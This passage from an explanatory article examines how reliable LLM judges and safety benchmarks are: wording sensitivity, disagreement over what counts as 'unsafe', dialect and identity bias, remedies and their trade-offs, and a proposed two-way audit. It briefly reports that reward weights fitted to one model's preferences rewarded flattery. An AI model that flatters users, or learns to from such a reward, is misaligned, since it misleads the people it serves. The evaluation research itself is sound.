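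These results don't show which prompt produced the right verdicts, because nobody checked them against human labels. The prompts may also have differed slightly in meaning, and a judge that follows both correctly would then look unstable. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of judges' sensitivity to wording, raises this problem about its own design.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) collected replies from 13 open models and scored each reply with the full scoring methods of five benchmarks. On the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own method classified 97.4% of replies as unsafe, while the other four classified about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% as unsafe.

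Much of that spread comes from different definitions of "unsafe", not errors. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench, which gave 12%, requires specific harmful details. A reader who sees only "unsafe rate" can't tell which definition was used. Models at either end of the safety ranking mostly stayed there, but one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 places.

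The benchmarks also agreed less about some kinds of harm than others. Their rankings of models correlated at 0.84 for fraud, but only 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, and 0.29 for privacy. In the last two categories, whether a text does harm often depends on the setting. Zhang found no variation for harassment, but only because the judge labeled none of the harassment replies harmful under any prompt.

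Both papers recommend publishing the full instructions given to the judge, and Zhang also suggests reporting the range of scores across several wordings of those instructions. The range would show readers how much a score depends on the wording. Choosing between the wordings would still require people to label the disputed replies.

### What each remedy gives up

The simplest remedy is to hide the source. If an economics journal removes filenames and authors' names before an LLM judge reads a paper, they can't affect the verdict, and the journal loses little if it is judging how well the paper is written. But for posts with reclaimed slurs, hiding the author removes the most useful fact. Dorn and colleagues' annotators often gave the same post opposite verdicts depending on whether its author was an insider, so no single verdict can suit both cases. Dialect is also harder to hide than a name,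 because it is part of the text. Translating every comment into standard English first would introduce errors and could make friendly banter read like an insult.

Deliberately supplying context keeps the relevant facts, but it helps only if the judge uses them properly. Alloula and colleagues found that judges often fail to follow a changed safety policy. They also cite an earlier benchmark on which the best judge barely reached 55% accuracy when it had to take supplied context into account. The context must also be true. A platform already knows which community a comment appeared in, what rules apply there and which comment it answers. These facts are safer to supply than claims about an author's identity because users can't easily fake them.

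A separate cut-off for each group would correct a uniform offset. In the invented example, a cut-off of 0.6 for the affected group restores exactly the error rates that everyone else has at 0.5. But the platform has to know who belongs to the group. Suppose it relies on a dialect detector that recognises 80% of the group's comments. The other 20% still face the lower cut-off, so the classifier flags

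0.8 × 2.3% + 0.2 × 15.9% ≈ 5.0%

of the group's harmless comments, more than twice the rate for everyone else. Harmful comments that the detector wrongly assigns to the group benefit from the higher cut-off, which misses half of them. And if the classifier is simply worse at telling insults from jokes in AAE, moving the cut-off only exchanges one kind of error for the other.

Developers can instead retrain the judge to ignore an irrelevant feature, as Kumar and colleagues did with random identity prefixes. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar attempt for dialect. The researchers showed models pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in standard English, and had them rate the writers' traits. Fine-tuning reduced the bias for only five of 12 traits, including stupidity and incoherence. The bias was also stronger when models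 saw both versions together, so a judge that grades answers individually may be less affected than one that compares them. As with hiding information, retraining may lead the judge to ignore the feature even when it matters.

Gaebler and colleagues limited what the reward model could learn. They turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into 329 criteria and used 89 of them. A language model scored each answer on each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. One criterion measured whether the chatbot treated comparable people differently, but not which gender benefited. The reward model therefore had no direct way to learn a preference for stereotypical jobs, and the recommendations of chatbots trained with it changed little as the researchers made the labels more biased.

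The weights also made problems visible. For example, those fitted to Gemma 3 12B's preferences rewarded flattery, which the constitution discourages, and the researchers could correct the weight by hand. But this kind of reward can't reflect anything the criteria leave out. Bias could also return through a criterion that happens to correlate with gender, or through the language model that scores the criteria.

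### A two-way audit

These remedies can all make a judge more stable by making it less responsive, and an audit that tests only irrelevant changes would count that as pure improvement. A useful audit needs two sets of pairs. In one set, the verdict should stay the same, as when the same essay has two different filenames. In the other, it should change, as when the same mocking comment appears in r/RoastMe and in a forum for bereaved people. The audit then reports two rates:

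S = share of the first set in which the verdict stays the same

R = share of the second set in which the verdict changes as it should

Either rate alone is easy to game, as these invented judges show:

| Judge | S | R |
|---|---|---|
| Never changes its verdict | 100% | 0% |
| Always changes its verdict | 0% | 100% |
| Changes at random in 30% of pairs | 70% | 30% |
| Mostly responds to relevant context | 95% | 80% |

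The first judge would pass any test of bias without reading the text. The second would pass any test of sensitivity.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), who define these two rates in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, slightly overstate their case when they argue that no single number can separate a valid judge from a broken one. The rates add up to 100% for the first three judges in the table, and for any judge whose verdict changes are unrelated to what is relevant, so a total well above 100% rules them all out. But the total hides which kind of error a judge makes. A judge with an S of 95% and an R of 32% has the same total as one with an S of 32% and an R of 95%, although the second changes its verdict in most of the cases where it shouldn't.

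In one study, seven judges assessed whether original and edited versions of scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits changed only the format, style or word order. Others made the claim stronger or broader, for example by deleting "may" or by extending a result from one river basin to all basins. The judges kept their verdict in 94.5% of the pairs where it should have stayed the same, but changed it in only 31.9% of the pairs where it should have changed. They noticed an extension to a new domain 44.5% of the time and a deleted hedge only 21.0% of the time, so an audit should include several kinds of edits that ought to change the verdict.

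Deciding which pairs belong in which set is the difficult part. Chen and colleagues had three people label 478 pairs, and had to drop the edits that only made a sentence longer because the annotators could not agree on whether these changed the claim. Annotators would probably disagree more about slurs or community norms. An audit of these topics should use pairs on which most members of the community agree, and report the disputed ones separately.

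Noise also affects both rates. A judge that ignores context but changes 10% of its verdicts on a repeat run would have an S of 90% and an R of up to 10%. The audit should therefore begin with repeat runs, as *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for inspecting LLM judges, does before altering anything. Another tool, *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), already combines edits that should reverse a verdict with format and phrasing changes that should not. Neither tool tests different communities, but the same procedure would work for them.

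The definition of a verdict should depend on how the score is used. For a reward model, the verdict is which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher. For a toxicity classifier, it is whether a comment scores above or below the platform's actual cut-off. For a safety benchmark, the audit should also check how much the models' rates of harmful responses and their ranking change.

Training, like testing, can fail by being one-sided. When Kou and colleagues trained a small OLMo-2 model only to prefer replies in AAE or Singlish for users of those varieties, it began inserting dialect features into its replies to people writing standard English, about 0.6 per 100 words. After they added examples that penalised unwanted or exaggerated dialect, the model matched users' dialects more than before, and the insertions almost disappeared. It still used some dialect when users explicitly asked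 for standard English, and the same method had little effect on a larger model, Qwen3 8B.
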